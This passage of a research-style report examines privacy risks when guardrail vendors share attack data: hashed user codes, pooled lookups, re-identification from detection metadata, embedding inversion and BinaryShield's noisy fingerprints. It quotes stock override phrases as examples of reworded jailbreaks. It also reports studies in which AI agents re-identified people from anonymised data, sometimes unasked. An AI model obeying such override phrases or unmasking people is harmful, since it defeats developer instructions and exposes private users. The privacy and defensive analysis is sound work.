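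Vercel, whose gateway connects applications to models from several companies, also tells deployers to hash usernames and email addresses. It limits the identifier to 64 characters, the length of a SHA-256 hash in hexadecimal.

Anthropic is also testing a more detailed system, *User Profiles*, which lets a company that builds on Claude register its customers and attach a profile number to each request. According to *Crea profilo utente*, Anthropic's reference page for creating a profile, the company can supply separate hashes of the customer's email address and name. It can also give the customer's real name, their country, the date they opened their account, and whether it has suspended or blocked them. All of these fields are optional, and Anthropic does not verify what companies enter.

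The reference page says that the company computes the hashes but doesn't specify a function, salt or key, which leaves those choices to each company. If every company used plain SHA-256, a customer's email would have the same hash everywhere, and Anthropic could recognise someone blocked by one company when they signed up with another. Anthropic could also hash guessed email addresses and look for matches, and the country and sign-up date would help it narrow the candidates. Neither would be possible if each company used its own secret key.

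At least one smaller vendor, Allowly, which manages permissions for AI agents, specifies a keyed hash. Its *PII-safe identifiers* explains how a customer can turn an email address into a code using a secret that never leaves the customer's own software, so Allowly receives neither the address nor the secret. Allowly tells customers to treat the secret as permanent and back it up, because changing it changes every user's code and may leave permissions attached to codes that no longer match any user.

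### Following one person through a stable code

Even a code that nobody can reverse lets a recipient see which requests came from the same person. Suppose the clinic's patient uses a general-purpose chatbot whose deployer gives each user a random UUID. On Monday the patient asks about HIV tests, and on Thursday they paste in a job application and ask for help with the wording. If the model provider keeps both prompts, it can use the UUID to link the name and employer in the application to the question about HIV tests, without knowing how the deployer made the code.

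AOL's search data had the same weakness, because all of a user's searches were grouped under one code. Model providers may be better able to connect such details than readers of a hashed threat feed, because providers receive the readable prompts as well as the code.

OpenAI tells deployers to preserve these links by sending the same identifier each time. It says identifiers do not carry over automatically between its interfaces or between sessions. This makes sense for catching misuse, because requests that look harmless individually may look harmful as a series.

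Limniotis argues that whether a person's code stays the same should depend on what it is used for. A university that wants to count each student's library visits needs one code per student across its systems, while a platform running several unrelated surveys should give each participant a new code for every response. An organisation can also keep a person's code the same within each dataset but change it between datasets. A deployer could do this by hashing its user IDs with a separate key for each model provider. Each provider could still block a persistent abuser, but two providers could not combine their records by comparing codes.

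ScrambleDB, another design that Limniotis describes, hides these links even from the organisation that stores the data. It puts each attribute in a separate table under unrelated codes. For guardrail records, attack categories would be in one table and regions in another. When an authorised recipient needs both, the system joins them and issues fresh codes, so recipients of different joins can't use the codes to link their results. Each recipient still sees which attributes belong to the same person, which it needs to detect repeated misuse.

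### Why a pool that can match can also guess

If several deployers want to check whether an address blocked by one of them has also appeared at another, the same address must produce the same code for all of them. Someone must therefore be able to compute the code for an address and compare it with the pooled codes, and that person can test guessed addresses in the same way. The same is true of prompts. A better hash function can't prevent this, because looking up a real address and testing a guess are the same operation. The deployers can only decide who is able to perform it and how often.

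Keyed hashing alone has a drawback whoever holds the key. If every member of the pool has it, any member can test guesses at other members' prompts or addresses by hashing them and looking for matches. If only a central operator has it, members must send the operator their raw prompts or addresses for hashing, which removes much of the privacy that hashing was meant to provide.

An oblivious pseudorandom function, or OPRF, lets a server apply its secret key to an input it can't see, so members don't have to send raw data. In one common design, the member converts its input into a mathematical value *h*, raises it to a random power *r* and sends *h*ʳ, which looks random to the server. The server raises this to the power of its secret key *k* and returns *h*ʳᵏ. The member then undoes its random power, leaving *h*ᵏ. Any member who starts with the same input ends with the same *h*ᵏ, so the codes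 match across the pool. The members never see *k* and can't feasibly work it out from the results.

Two organisations can use an OPRF for private set intersection, which finds the entries their private lists have in common. Limniotis describes a version in which organisation A holds the key. Organisation B uses the OPRF to obtain codes for its own entries without revealing those entries to A. A then sends B the codes for A's entries. B finds the codes on both lists and tells A which entries they share.

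The protocol hides the entries that don't match, but it doesn't verify that entries are genuine. If B could submit all 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, it would learn every IPv4 address on A's list. A could cheat in the same way, because B reports the matches back to it. An employer could submit a confidential memo to a pool of hashed prompts and find out whether anyone had pasted it into a chatbot.

Operators therefore have to limit each member's queries. A member allowed 1,000 queries a day would need almost 12,000 years to try every IPv4 address. But the member could check the home addresses of 1,000 particular people in a day, so a limit protects the list as a whole much better than it protects people a member already suspects. The limit also fails if one person can join under many names. Leaked-password checkers already use private lookups of this kind and face the same problem.

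Query limits don't restrict the key holder, who can compute codes for as many guesses as it likes but still needs something to compare them with. Limniotis notes that it could recover an identifier if it somehow learned the corresponding code. The organisation that runs the key server should therefore not also store the pool's records. The pool could also use secret sharing to divide the key among, say, five organisations, so that any three could reconstruct it but two would learn nothing about it. Anyone who wanted to guess without limit would then need the help of three of them.

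## Re-identification from detection metadata

A pool could avoid the guessing problem by sharing no hashes, only detection metadata such as the time of a flag, its category and the tool in use. Nobody can reconstruct a prompt's wording from these fields, but they may still reveal who wrote it.

An observer can re-identify a user from a combination of ordinary values that fits only one person. For example, perhaps only one person in a given town uses a chatbot at three in the morning. An observer can also match the telemetry to a second record that shares a value with it and includes a name, such as a work log that shows who was online when the guardrail flagged a prompt. Observers often need both methods, because a unique record doesn't reveal who the user is until something links it to a name.

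The New York taxi data show how two fairly harmless records can expose someone's movements when matched. According to *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data*, press photographs of celebrities often showed the cab's number, so people could find the celebrities' journeys in the trip records. *Location Privacy for Mobile Crowd Sensing through Population Mapping* (Shin, Cornelius and colleagues, 2015) describes the same danger in apps that gather traffic or pollution readings from people's phones. The time and place of a reading could be enough to reveal who sent it, even if the reading contained no identifying information.

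### How few details single someone out

The best-known measurement comes from mobile phones. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues studied 15 months of location data from 1.5 million people. The data gave each person's position by the hour, only to the precision of the phone company's antennas. Four of these points were enough to single out 95% of the people.

Making the data less precise did little to reduce uniqueness, which fell roughly as the 1/10 power of the resolution. Data ten times coarser would still have about 79% of the original uniqueness (10^−0.1 ≈ 0.79).

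The 95% figure does not hold for every dataset. In phone data from the Chinese city of Shenzhen, *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75% of people, and that more points raised the share only to about 80%. *Spatio-temporal techniques for user identification by means of GPS mobility data* found that removing decimal places from GPS coordinates generally made people less unique. But a larger population does not solve the problem for long location histories, according to *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*.

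Fixed personal details can be as revealing as movements. In *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) used census data on 3 million people in the United States and found that date of birth, area of residence, marital status and gender together singled out 78.7% of them. Their statistical model estimated that 99.98% of Americans would be correctly re-identified in any dataset with 15 such attributes.

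Some companies and statisticians objected that a match does not prove identity. Most published datasets cover only a sample of people, so a record that seems to fit one person may belong to someone else. The researchers gave the example of an insurer that publishes records on 1,000 of its 100,000 Californian customers. An employer finds only one record that fits an employee with breast cancer, and the insurer replies that any of the other 99,000 customers might fit equally well.

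Their model estimates how much that reply is worth. Suppose *n* people could be behind a record, and each has a probability *p* of sharing its values. The chance that a person with those values is the only one is

ξ = (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

and the chance that a match has found the right person is

κ = (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / (np)

The second figure is higher because a guess among two or three people is sometimes right. If three people share the same values, none of them is unique, but a guess still has a one-in-three chance of being right.

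The researchers applied this to a famous case from 1997, when Latanya Sweeney used the postcode, date of birth and gender of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, to find his medical records. They calculated a 58% chance that he was the only person with those details and a 77% chance that Sweeney had the right man. If the records had also shown that he had five children, the second figure would have been 99.8%.

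In these formulas, *np* is the expected number of people who fit the record. Each extra field in a guardrail record reduces *p*, and having more possible users increases *n*. An employer with 50 staff can therefore identify someone much more easily than a stranger who must consider a million users.

Identification gets harder as a group grows, at a rate that depends on the technique. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) describes this decline with a two-parameter formula. One parameter is entropy, the measure of average uncertainty used earlier for prompts, and the other describes how many rare combinations the data contain. Researchers can fit both to results from small groups, then forecast results for larger ones. For example, a technique that identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000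 should identify only about 21% in a group of 10,000.

The formula closely fitted 476 measured curves. Its forecasts for groups ten times larger than those measured were typically off by about 5 percentage points for exact matches on fixed details and 10 for machine-learning techniques.

By this forecast, recognising people by their writing style works within a small set of known authors but fails quickly beyond 100 to 1,000 people. Face recognition loses accuracy much more slowly, and one system would pick the right person from the whole world's population 62% of the time. The researchers also warn against relying on a low average, because a technique that identifies only 5% of people may identify those with the most unusual records.

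### When records add up to a history

Many weak clues can identify a person when they are linked by one code, as happened with the search logs AOL released in 2006. Within days, *The New York Times* had traced user 4417749 to a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, houses sold in a particular development and several people with her surname. Together, these searches left reporters with very few people to call, though none identified her alone. Identifying her also linked her name to her searches about numb fingers and single men of 60.

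In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) re-examined the AOL logs using an AI agent that could search the web. They removed histories in which people had searched for their own names or pasted in a CV, then chose 40 with repeated searches about the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. The agent proposed names, and the researchers confirmed 10 of them against public records.

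The researchers picked promising histories with more than 200 searches each, so the one-in-four rate does not apply to ordinary users. Still, the result suggests that the widow in Lilburn was not an isolated case. The researchers also point out that once a history is linked to a name, every search in it about illness, legal trouble or debt is linked to that person too.

Detection metadata contain no search terms, but if each record carries a stable code for the user, the times, regions and tools recorded under that code accumulate much as search terms would. After a few weeks, these records may show a recognisable routine.

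### Cheaper detective work

Re-identification used to need an expert, a purpose-built algorithm and hours of checking. That effort protected most people, since nobody would go to so much trouble over someone who wasn't well known. Language models now do much of this work.

Ko and colleagues repeated a well-known attack on film ratings that Netflix had published without names. They gave an agent the anonymous ratings of 1,000 users and a few ratings from one of them, with errors added to the stars and dates, and asked it to find that user. The agents had general instructions in plain English and no special algorithm. With only two ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time and Claude 4.5 succeeded 53.3% of the time, compared with 56.0% or 60.2% for the specialised method, depending on its settings. With four or more ratings, both models exceeded 90%.

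Another of their experiments used data closer to guardrail metadata. The researchers invented pairs of 10-person tables, with exactly one person in both. In some pairs, the shared clues were times and places, such as when people started work and when they entered a restricted area. For these pairs, GPT-5 succeeded in 90% of cases when asked to find someone who appeared in both tables, and Claude 4.5 succeeded in 85%.

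When asked only for a routine analysis of the same tables, Claude 4.5 still identified the person in 70% of cases and GPT-5 in 25%. An analyst who gave an agent a guardrail log and a staff rota and asked only for a summary might also get a name. Across all types of clue, an instruction to protect privacy reduced the average rate for routine requests to 7% for Claude 4.5 and zero for GPT-5. Identifying people from real logs would be harder, because these tables were tiny and always contained one correct match.

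The clearest figures on the cost of re-identification come from online profiles. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. An AI agent with web access correctly identified 67% of the users, and 90% of the names it gave were right. It cost $1 to $4 per profile to do work that the researchers say could take a human investigator hours.

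They argue that a skilled investigator would find everything the models find. The models make the search cheaper, though, which makes it practical to try to identify everyone in a dataset instead of one governor or celebrity. Their 67% figure probably overstates the danger to people who are trying to stay anonymous, because people who link to their LinkedIn pages tend to be careless about what else they reveal. On the other hand, newer models outperform the ones in both studies.

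Users are much easier to re-identify when there is more material to match. Lermen and colleagues also tried to match users' posts in one film forum with the same users' posts in others. At the same 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

All of these studies used more detailed data than a single guardrail verdict, which records one time rather than four and a region rather than a specific antenna. The Hacker News result depended on what people had written, which metadata doesn't include. Even readable conversations often aren't enough to identify someone. When Ko and colleagues gave an agent 30 ChatGPT conversations with the names masked, from a group of at most 12 people, it correctly named one person. Most of the conversations led only to a broad set of candidates.

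Someone with a single guardrail verdict and no other information usually could not identify the user, but someone who also has a second set of records might be able to.

### One invented record, field by field

A hypothetical parcel company has 2,000 employees, all of whom can use an AI assistant. One night a guardrail flags a prompt and sends a record to a shared pool. The record contains no text, no hash and no code for the user. Its other fields resemble those in records from real products, such as the guardrail described in OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* guide.

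A manager at the company sees the record and also has a work log showing when each employee was using the assistant, from which region and with which tool. The table uses invented numbers to show the manager's search, field by field.

| Field | Value | Employees who still fit |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The parcel company | 2,000 |
| Region | North-west England | 300 |
| Time | Tuesday, 02:14:37 | 5 |
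| Tool | Email | 1 |
| Category | Self-harm | 1 |
| Confidence score | 0.91 | 1 |
| Prompt length | 212 tokens | 1 |

The customer field rules out everyone who works elsewhere, and the region rules out most of the company. The time is the most identifying field, but only because the manager's log also contains times. Five people in the region were using the assistant at that moment, and only one of them was using it with email. An outsider without the log would know only that some employee in the north-west had triggered a flag at night.

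The length and the score reveal almost nothing about a person, and here they don't reduce the number of candidates, but either could still confirm a match. If the company also logs the length of each request, an entry for 212 tokens at 02:14:37 would point to the right employee even without the tool field. A confidence score recorded to several decimal places could identify a single request if another log contained the same score.

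The category doesn't help the manager identify the employee, but it is the most harmful part of the record once the manager knows who it is about. Adding a name to a record that lists only a time, a tool and "self-harm" turns a statistic into a claim about someone's mental health, which the manager learns without reading the prompt. Categories such as sexual content or extremism could be nearly as damaging.

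The claim may also be wrong. The employee might have been writing to a bereaved colleague, or asking how to help a friend. A score of 0.91 measures the guardrail's confidence in its label, but a manager could easily read it as a 91% chance that the employee is in danger. Because the text is left out to protect the employee's privacy, the manager cannot use it to correct the mistake.

Now suppose the guardrail rounds the time to the hour, as SafePrompt says it does. Between two and three o'clock, 12 employees in the region used the assistant, and 4 of them used it with email. If each of those four is equally likely to have written the prompt, the manager has a one in four chance of picking the right person. That is an improvement, but a manager willing to act on suspicion may now also suspect three employees who had nothing to do with the flag.

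Rounding gives the least protection at quiet times. At eleven in the morning, an hour might cover 150 people instead of 12. Rounding to the day would leave the manager with, say, 70 people who had used email with the assistant, but the pool would no longer show an attack spreading from one company to the next over an afternoon.

A stable user code would undo much of the benefit. If a second record with the same code arrived the following week, it might fit five employees, only one of whom was also among the four who fit the first record, and that would identify the user. De Montjoye and colleagues found the same effect on a larger scale when coarser times and places did little to hide people with long histories.

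The guardrail could instead leave the customer's identity out of the record. Suppose 200 people across all the vendor's customers in the region used email with their assistants during that hour, including the parcel company's four. If the record gives only the hour, there is a 2% chance it came from the parcel company and a 0.5% chance it came from any particular one of those four people.

Removing the customer field protects privacy much less if the time stays exact. Very few companies would have a request of 212 tokens at 02:14:37, so a manager who found one in the company's own log could be fairly confident that it was the same request. Other fields can also reveal the customer. If the parcel company is the vendor's only customer in north-west England, the region alone identifies it.

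These changes affect only what the pool's readers can learn, not what the vendor or the company already holds.

### Detecting attacks without keeping the text

A deployer might accept these risks more readily if it could stop storing prompts, and one experiment suggests it could do so without losing much ability to detect attacks. Two summaries on the website BestHub describe the experiment: DeepHub IMBA's *Can Prompt Injection Be Detected Without Storing Conversation Logs?* and Data Party THU's *Can LLM Attack Detection Work Without Storing Any Conversation Text?*. Both are reposts, and neither names the original study or its authors.

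Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, generated conversations in eight scenarios, of which five were attacks and three were harmless. Software read each message once, calculated a set of numbers and deleted the text. The full set had 28 numbers for each conversation. Seventeen came from the wording, such as how closely a message resembled a known jailbreak. The other 11 did not depend on the wording and included the conversation's length, how fast it grew and how often the user tried again after a refusal.

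The experimenters measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. The score was 0.982 with all 28 numbers and 0.968 with only the 11 that did not depend on the wording.

The second F1 score is approximately 98.5% of the first. Data Party THU misreads this ratio as the share of attacks the system can still detect.

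The test also favoured the text-free detector. Three of the five kinds of attack were retries after refusals, attempts to fill the model's memory with text, and abnormal sequences of tool use. These are patterns of behaviour, so a detector that counts retries and tokens should recognise them. Generated conversations are also probably tidier than real ones. According to the summaries, detection of subtle jailbreaks suffered most from losing the wording, and deleting the text makes individual alarms harder to investigate.

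Even so, the result is a good reason to collect less data. A deployer that mainly wants to catch people who keep rephrasing a forbidden request may not need to store what they wrote.

The absence of text is a poor reason to treat the remaining numbers as harmless. Eleven numbers were enough to separate attackers from ordinary users almost perfectly, so they evidently preserve a lot about how someone uses a chatbot. The summaries report no test of whether the same numbers could tell one ordinary user from another. A person's habits of retrying and writing long messages might well be distinctive in a small company, even if they are too common to identify anyone among millions.

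### Whether the tool and region are private

BinaryShield, the system for sharing fingerprints of suspicious prompts, attaches metadata to each fingerprint, such as the region and the tools the model used. Gill calls these fields "non-private" and says services can safely share them because they contain no sensitive data. With this metadata, two services that see similar prompts can be more confident that they are facing the same attack if both prompts involve an email tool.

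The same match could connect a record to a person. Even harmless words like "email" and "north-west England" narrowed the candidates in the parcel company's record, from 2,000 to 300 and then from five to one. Whether a field is private depends on how many people share its value and what other data the recipient has. BinaryShield's fingerprints go to other services within the same organisation, which limits who sees them, but those services may hold the usage logs needed to complete a match.

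Gill did not evaluate the metadata, because no public dataset of it existed. The claim that the metadata is safe therefore rests on what each field contains, without a test of what the fields reveal together. The claim is probably right about a single record from a consumer chatbot with millions of users in each region.

NVIDIA's telemetry for NeMo Guardrails is much more limited. It leaves out all measurements of individual requests, including token counts and response times. Because it contains no verdicts to trace to anyone, it could not include a record like the parcel company's.

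The software details in telemetry might single out an installation. Web browsers reveal similar details, and Rocher and colleagues forecast that these would identify a device among 4 billion devices with 75% accuracy. Even with a new session ID each time, an unusual combination of program versions and safety features could suggest that two sessions came from the same machine.

Recognising the installation at a hospital with thousands of patients would expose the hospital's choice of software but nothing about any patient. The telemetry comes closest to personal information when a hobbyist runs the library on a home computer, because the installation has only one user. Even then, someone who recognised the installation would learn which safety features the hobbyist had switched on and when the program was running.

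## Embeddings and similarity fingerprints of prompts

An exact hash can't match a reworded attack. A user who finds that a guardrail blocks "Ignore your previous instructions" can try "Forget everything the developer told you", which means much the same but has an unrelated hash. To detect the second prompt from a record of the first, a pool has to share codes that are similar for prompts with similar meanings.

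An older technique called SimHash hashes each word or short phrase separately, then combines the hashes position by position, so that a bit of the final code is 1 if most of the hashes have a 1 there. Texts that share most of their words get codes that differ in only a few bits, so SimHash can spot an attack after someone changes a word or two. It would probably miss the connection between the two sentences above, because they share no words.

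Embeddings can match the two because they represent a text's meaning, whatever words it uses. They also have plenty of room for the exact wording of a short message. GTR-base, a free model that many researchers use, produces 768 numbers for each text, or 24,576 bits at the usual 32 bits per number. The clinic patient's message about moving an HIV test contains only about 200 bits of information by the Spanish and EU regulators' estimate.

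### What researchers have recovered from embeddings

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) showed that a program could turn embeddings back into text, which developers had often assumed was impossible. In its best test, the program, Vec2Text, reproduced 92% of passages word for word from their GTR-base embeddings. Those passages were 32 tokens long, or about 23 English words, which is slightly longer than the patient's 19-word message. The team also recovered full names from the embeddings of clinical notes, and concluded that embeddings need the same precautions as the raw text.

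In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the 32-token test and got 94%. But for an OpenAI embedding model, they recovered only 4.8% of 32-token passages exactly, compared with the 60.9% Morris and colleagues had reported. This is probably because the original team never released the version of Vec2Text trained for that length, so Seputis and colleagues had to use one meant for texts of up to 128 tokens.

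For passages of about 81 tokens, both teams found that the program recovered about 8% exactly. It recovered most of the words even when its copy was imperfect. The passages scored 84 out of 100 for word overlap, a measure that combines the share of recovered words that are correct with the share of original words that the program found.

Seputis and colleagues also tested Vec2Text on leaked passwords, which have little meaning for an embedding to capture. It recovered none of the passwords from the GTR-base embeddings, but from the OpenAI embeddings it recovered 36% of those rated easy to guess and 4% of those rated hard.

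*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, November 2026) tested two newer commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, on texts closer to what people type into a chatbot. It used 800 texts of each kind, each 60 to 80 characters long, a little shorter than the patient's message. The table shows the share of texts that Vec2Text reproduced exactly, ignoring capitalisation.

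| Kind of text | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related prompts | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General prompts | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| The general prompts, reworded | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of computer code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The health-related prompts were ordinary questions and instructions that contained words such as "symptom" or "doctor", not medical records. Many probably followed a stock pattern, which would make them easier to recover. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how many the program could have guessed without an embedding. They also gave the program much less computation per text than Morris and colleagues used in their best test, so these rates are not an upper limit.

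Recovery from longer texts is patchier. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) studied databases that keep embeddings on disk after a user has asked for their deletion. Vec2Text recovered 25.5% of the people's names and 46.4% of the places from the embeddings of 98 short biographies of living people, and 49.9% of the patients' surnames from those of 1,000 invented clinical records. When the researchers gave the program random numbers instead of embeddings as a check, it often wrote a name, but never the surname of a patient in the set. It recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes, which are full of doctors' shorthand, until the researchers retrained it on medical text.

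An inexact reconstruction of a text from its embedding can still reveal what the writer said. In *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025), Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov tested a program called ZSinvert on the openings of Enron emails. One email mentioned St. Lucie County, some printing and a picture that was making money. The reconstruction was barely grammatical but contained all three. GPT-4 judged that between 82% and 92% of the reconstructions leaked information about the original, depending on the embedding model. This was a low bar, because any information at all counted as a leak.

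ZSinvert does not need separate training for each embedding model, so switching to a new model offers little protection. It may be less accurate than its makers reported, though. They gave a word-overlap score of 54 for GTR-base, but *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 15 on a different mix of texts with some noise added.

### Embeddings exported beside hashes

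The optional exports from prompt-shield contain both an embedding and a SHA-256 hash of each flagged prompt, which is worse for privacy than the hash alone. A long personal message is hard to recover from its hash only because there are too many possible messages to try. The embedding greatly narrows the possibilities, and an attacker can then use the hash to check whether a reconstruction is exact.

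*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) reports that all surveyed methods for reconstructing text from embeddings require either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked texts with their embeddings. This requirement would hinder a thief who found a file of unlabelled numbers, but not a member of a pool that shares embeddings. Members must all use the same model to match each other's embeddings, so each already has access to it.

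Embeddings also make it easier to confirm a suspicion that someone submitted a particular text. If an employee makes a small edit to a confidential memo before pasting it into a prompt, the hashes of the memo and the prompt won't match. Their embeddings will probably still be close, because embeddings are designed to tolerate small changes.

None of these experiments used prompt-shield's exports, and many flagged prompts will be longer than the texts researchers have recovered exactly. The average prompt in LMSYS-Chat-1M was about 70 tokens. Exact recovery would probably be uncommon at that length, but someone with the embedding could often learn the prompt's topic and many of its words. A deployer should treat a file of embeddings like a file of slightly garbled prompts.

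### Protecting embeddings with noise or rounding

Morris and colleagues suggested adding a little random noise to each number in an embedding, too little to spoil matching but enough to disrupt Vec2Text. Seputis and colleagues confirmed that this worked. They also found that rounding each number to 8 bits was a simpler defence. Rounding hardly changed search results, but on four of five text collections it more than halved Vec2Text's BLEU score, which measures how many runs of words match the original.

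Adding noise to embeddings protects much less against a program designed to reconstruct text from noisy embeddings. Wang and colleagues built such a program and tested it on texts cut to 32 tokens. On GTR-base embeddings with the amount of noise earlier researchers had recommended, it scored 77 for word overlap, compared with 58 for a version of Vec2Text trained on noisy embeddings. Vec2Text scored 87 when there was no noise.

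Wang and colleagues also tested a public set of toxic prompts, which may be the closest published stand-in for the prompts a guardrail flags. Their program scored 89 on the noisy embeddings, the same as Vec2Text scored on the clean ones, so by this measure the noise barely protected the toxic prompts.

*DeepInvert* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about noise that developers add to the internal numbers of language models. It presents its results as a reason to add more noise, not as a flaw in the mathematics behind the noise. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) tries to use noise more efficiently by concentrating it on the parts of an embedding that reveal sensitive content. On six datasets, this defence leaked less than two existing methods and kept the embeddings more useful.

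The evidence on rounding is mixed too. When Chakraborttii and colleagues rounded their embeddings to 8 bits, Vec2Text kept 93% of its score. Their texts were longer, and Vec2Text had recovered them only roughly even without rounding, so perhaps there was little fine detail for rounding to destroy.

They also tested a secret transformation that rotates every embedding in the same way, which preserves the similarities between embeddings. Vec2Text recovered essentially nothing without the secret, but with it did as well as on the original embeddings. A pool would therefore face the same difficulty as with a keyed hash, because every member needs the secret to produce matching codes.

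### How BinaryShield makes a fingerprint

Gill and two other Microsoft researchers designed BinaryShield, which uses much coarser rounding and much more noise. The researchers accept that raw embeddings are unsafe to share. They wanted a code that one of a company's chatbot services could send to another when privacy rules forbid sending the prompt.

The system first removes personal data with Microsoft's Presidio software. In Gill's example, an instruction to move money out of John Smith's account keeps its structure, but labels such as [PERSON] replace his name, the amount and the account number. Anyone who reconstructed this text from its fingerprint would see the labels instead of those details. Redaction protects the clinic patient less, since that message contains no name. It might remove the days of the week, but it would probably leave the HIV test and the request not to ring at work.

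Next, an embedding model turns the redacted text into a list of numbers, and BinaryShield keeps only the sign of each one. A positive number becomes 1 and anything else becomes 0. For example, 0.03, −0.41, 0.27 and −0.02 become 1, 0, 1, 0. The code no longer shows that 0.27 was nine times as large as 0.03. This step is not unusual, since the popular Sentence-Transformers library can also turn 768 numbers into a 768-bit code this way (*Spruce*, 2026).

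BinaryShield then flips some of the bits at random. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed this technique, called randomised response, in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects. In a simple version, each respondent secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to answer truthfully or to say "yes" regardless. A "yes" then doesn't prove that the respondent's true answer is yes, but the researcher can still estimate how many people's true answer is yes.

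In BinaryShield, a setting called α controls the flips. The system keeps each bit with probability

p = e^α / (e^α + 1)

and flips it otherwise. At α = 1, *p* is about 0.731, so a 768-bit fingerprint has on average 0.269 × 768 ≈ 206 flipped bits. At α = 2, *p* is about 0.881 and the average falls to about 92 flips. Gill checked the formula on 500 prompts and measured an average of 206.45 flips at α = 1.

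The service sends the fingerprint and its metadata to the company's other services, which have already fingerprinted the prompts in their own logs. Each receiving service counts the bits that differ between the new fingerprint and each stored one (the Hamming distance) and treats any pair below a chosen threshold as a match. It reports back only the number of matches.

Codes can still be matched after the flips because unrelated codes differ so much. Two random 768-bit codes differ in about 384 places. If two services fingerprint the same prompt separately, each flips its own random selection of bits, so at α = 2 their codes differ in about 161 places. At α = 1 the figure rises to about 302, which is much closer to 384, so the services are more likely to confuse a real match with a coincidence.

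### How well the fingerprints match

Gill had GPT-4o rewrite real jailbreak prompts from a public collection, sometimes replacing a few words and sometimes paraphrasing the whole prompt. The test was to distinguish these pairs of original and rewritten attacks from an equal number of unrelated pairs of harmless prompts.

BinaryShield at α = 2 and SimHash both performed almost perfectly when up to ten words were changed. On full paraphrases, Gill reports an F1 score of 0.94 for BinaryShield and 0.77 for SimHash. BinaryShield's score is good for a code with 12% of its bits flipped. Even at α = 1.5, BinaryShield scored 0.90.

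A second experiment mixed the attacks with ordinary ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat collection to make a log of 100,000 prompts. When searching this log for a rewritten attack, BinaryShield ranked the right prompt first 79.2% of the time and in the top five 92.9% of the time. Unprotected embeddings ranked it first 85.3% of the time. BinaryShield's search was 38 times faster, because computers can compare bits much more quickly than the long lists of decimal numbers that make up embeddings.

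Accuracy falls much further with stronger noise. In a log of 50,000 prompts, BinaryShield ranked the correct prompt first 72.6% of the time at α = 1.5 but only 44% of the time at α = 1. It never ranked the correct prompt first at α = 0.1, where almost half of the bits flip.

These tests were limited to English prompts and to paraphrases written by GPT-4o. Human attackers may reword their prompts in ways that change the embedding more. Gill checked that the paraphrases still looked like attacks. Microsoft's own attack detector flagged 78.0% of them, compared with 80.4% of the originals.

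The F1 score also comes from a test in which half of the pairs were real matches. Gill's precision (0.92) and recall (0.95) imply that BinaryShield wrongly matched about 8% of the unrelated pairs. At that rate, searching 100,000 unrelated prompts for one fingerprint would return about 8,000 false matches. A service would need a stricter threshold, which would miss more reworded attacks. Gill acknowledges that the best thresholds in these tests may not suit other data.

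False matches affect privacy as well as accuracy, because each one draws attention to a prompt in another service's log, and the person who wrote it may have no connection with the attack.

### The privacy budget of a whole fingerprint

BinaryShield's formal privacy claim rests on differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much an output can reveal. This limit is called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. The budget for a single bit is α. A recipient is e^α times as likely to see a 1 when the true bit is 1 as when it is 0. That is about 2.7 times as likely at α = 1 and 7.4 times at α = 2, so one bit on its own gives only a modest clue.

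A recipient sees all the bits, however, and the clues add up. Suppose the codes of two prompts differ in *m* places before any flipping. BinaryShield flips each bit independently, so the ratios multiply, and the fingerprint can favour one prompt over the other by a factor of up to

e^α × e^α × … × e^α = e^(αm)

By this textbook composition rule, the budgets of the separate bits add up to αm. In the worst case, where the two codes differ in every bit, the budget for a 768-bit fingerprint at α = 2 is 2 × 768 = 1,536.

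For comparison, Chakraborttii and colleagues, who used a different kind of noise, describe a budget of 10 as weak privacy. A limit of e^1,536 rules out practically nothing. More refined rules, which allow a tiny chance of a larger leak, give lower totals, but the total for two codes that differ at every position would still be over 1,000.

The table sets this worst-case budget beside the accuracy that Gill measured.

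| α | Share of bits flipped | Right prompt ranked first | Worst-case budget for 768 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 0% of 50,000-prompt searches | 77 |
| 0.75 | 32% | 14% of 50,000-prompt searches | 576 |
| 1 | 27% | 44% of 50,000-prompt searches | 768 |
| 1.5 | 18% | 73% of 50,000-prompt searches | 1,152 |
| 2 | 12% | 79% of 100,000-prompt searches | 1,536 |

The true budgets in the largest search were probably even higher. That search used a different OpenAI embedding model, and the storage Gill reports works out to roughly 3,000 bits per fingerprint. At α = 2, the worst-case budget would be about 6,000.

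No setting in the table combines a small privacy budget with useful matching. A total budget of 10 for 768 bits would require an α of about 0.013. BinaryShield would then flip 49.7% of the bits, making the fingerprint almost random.

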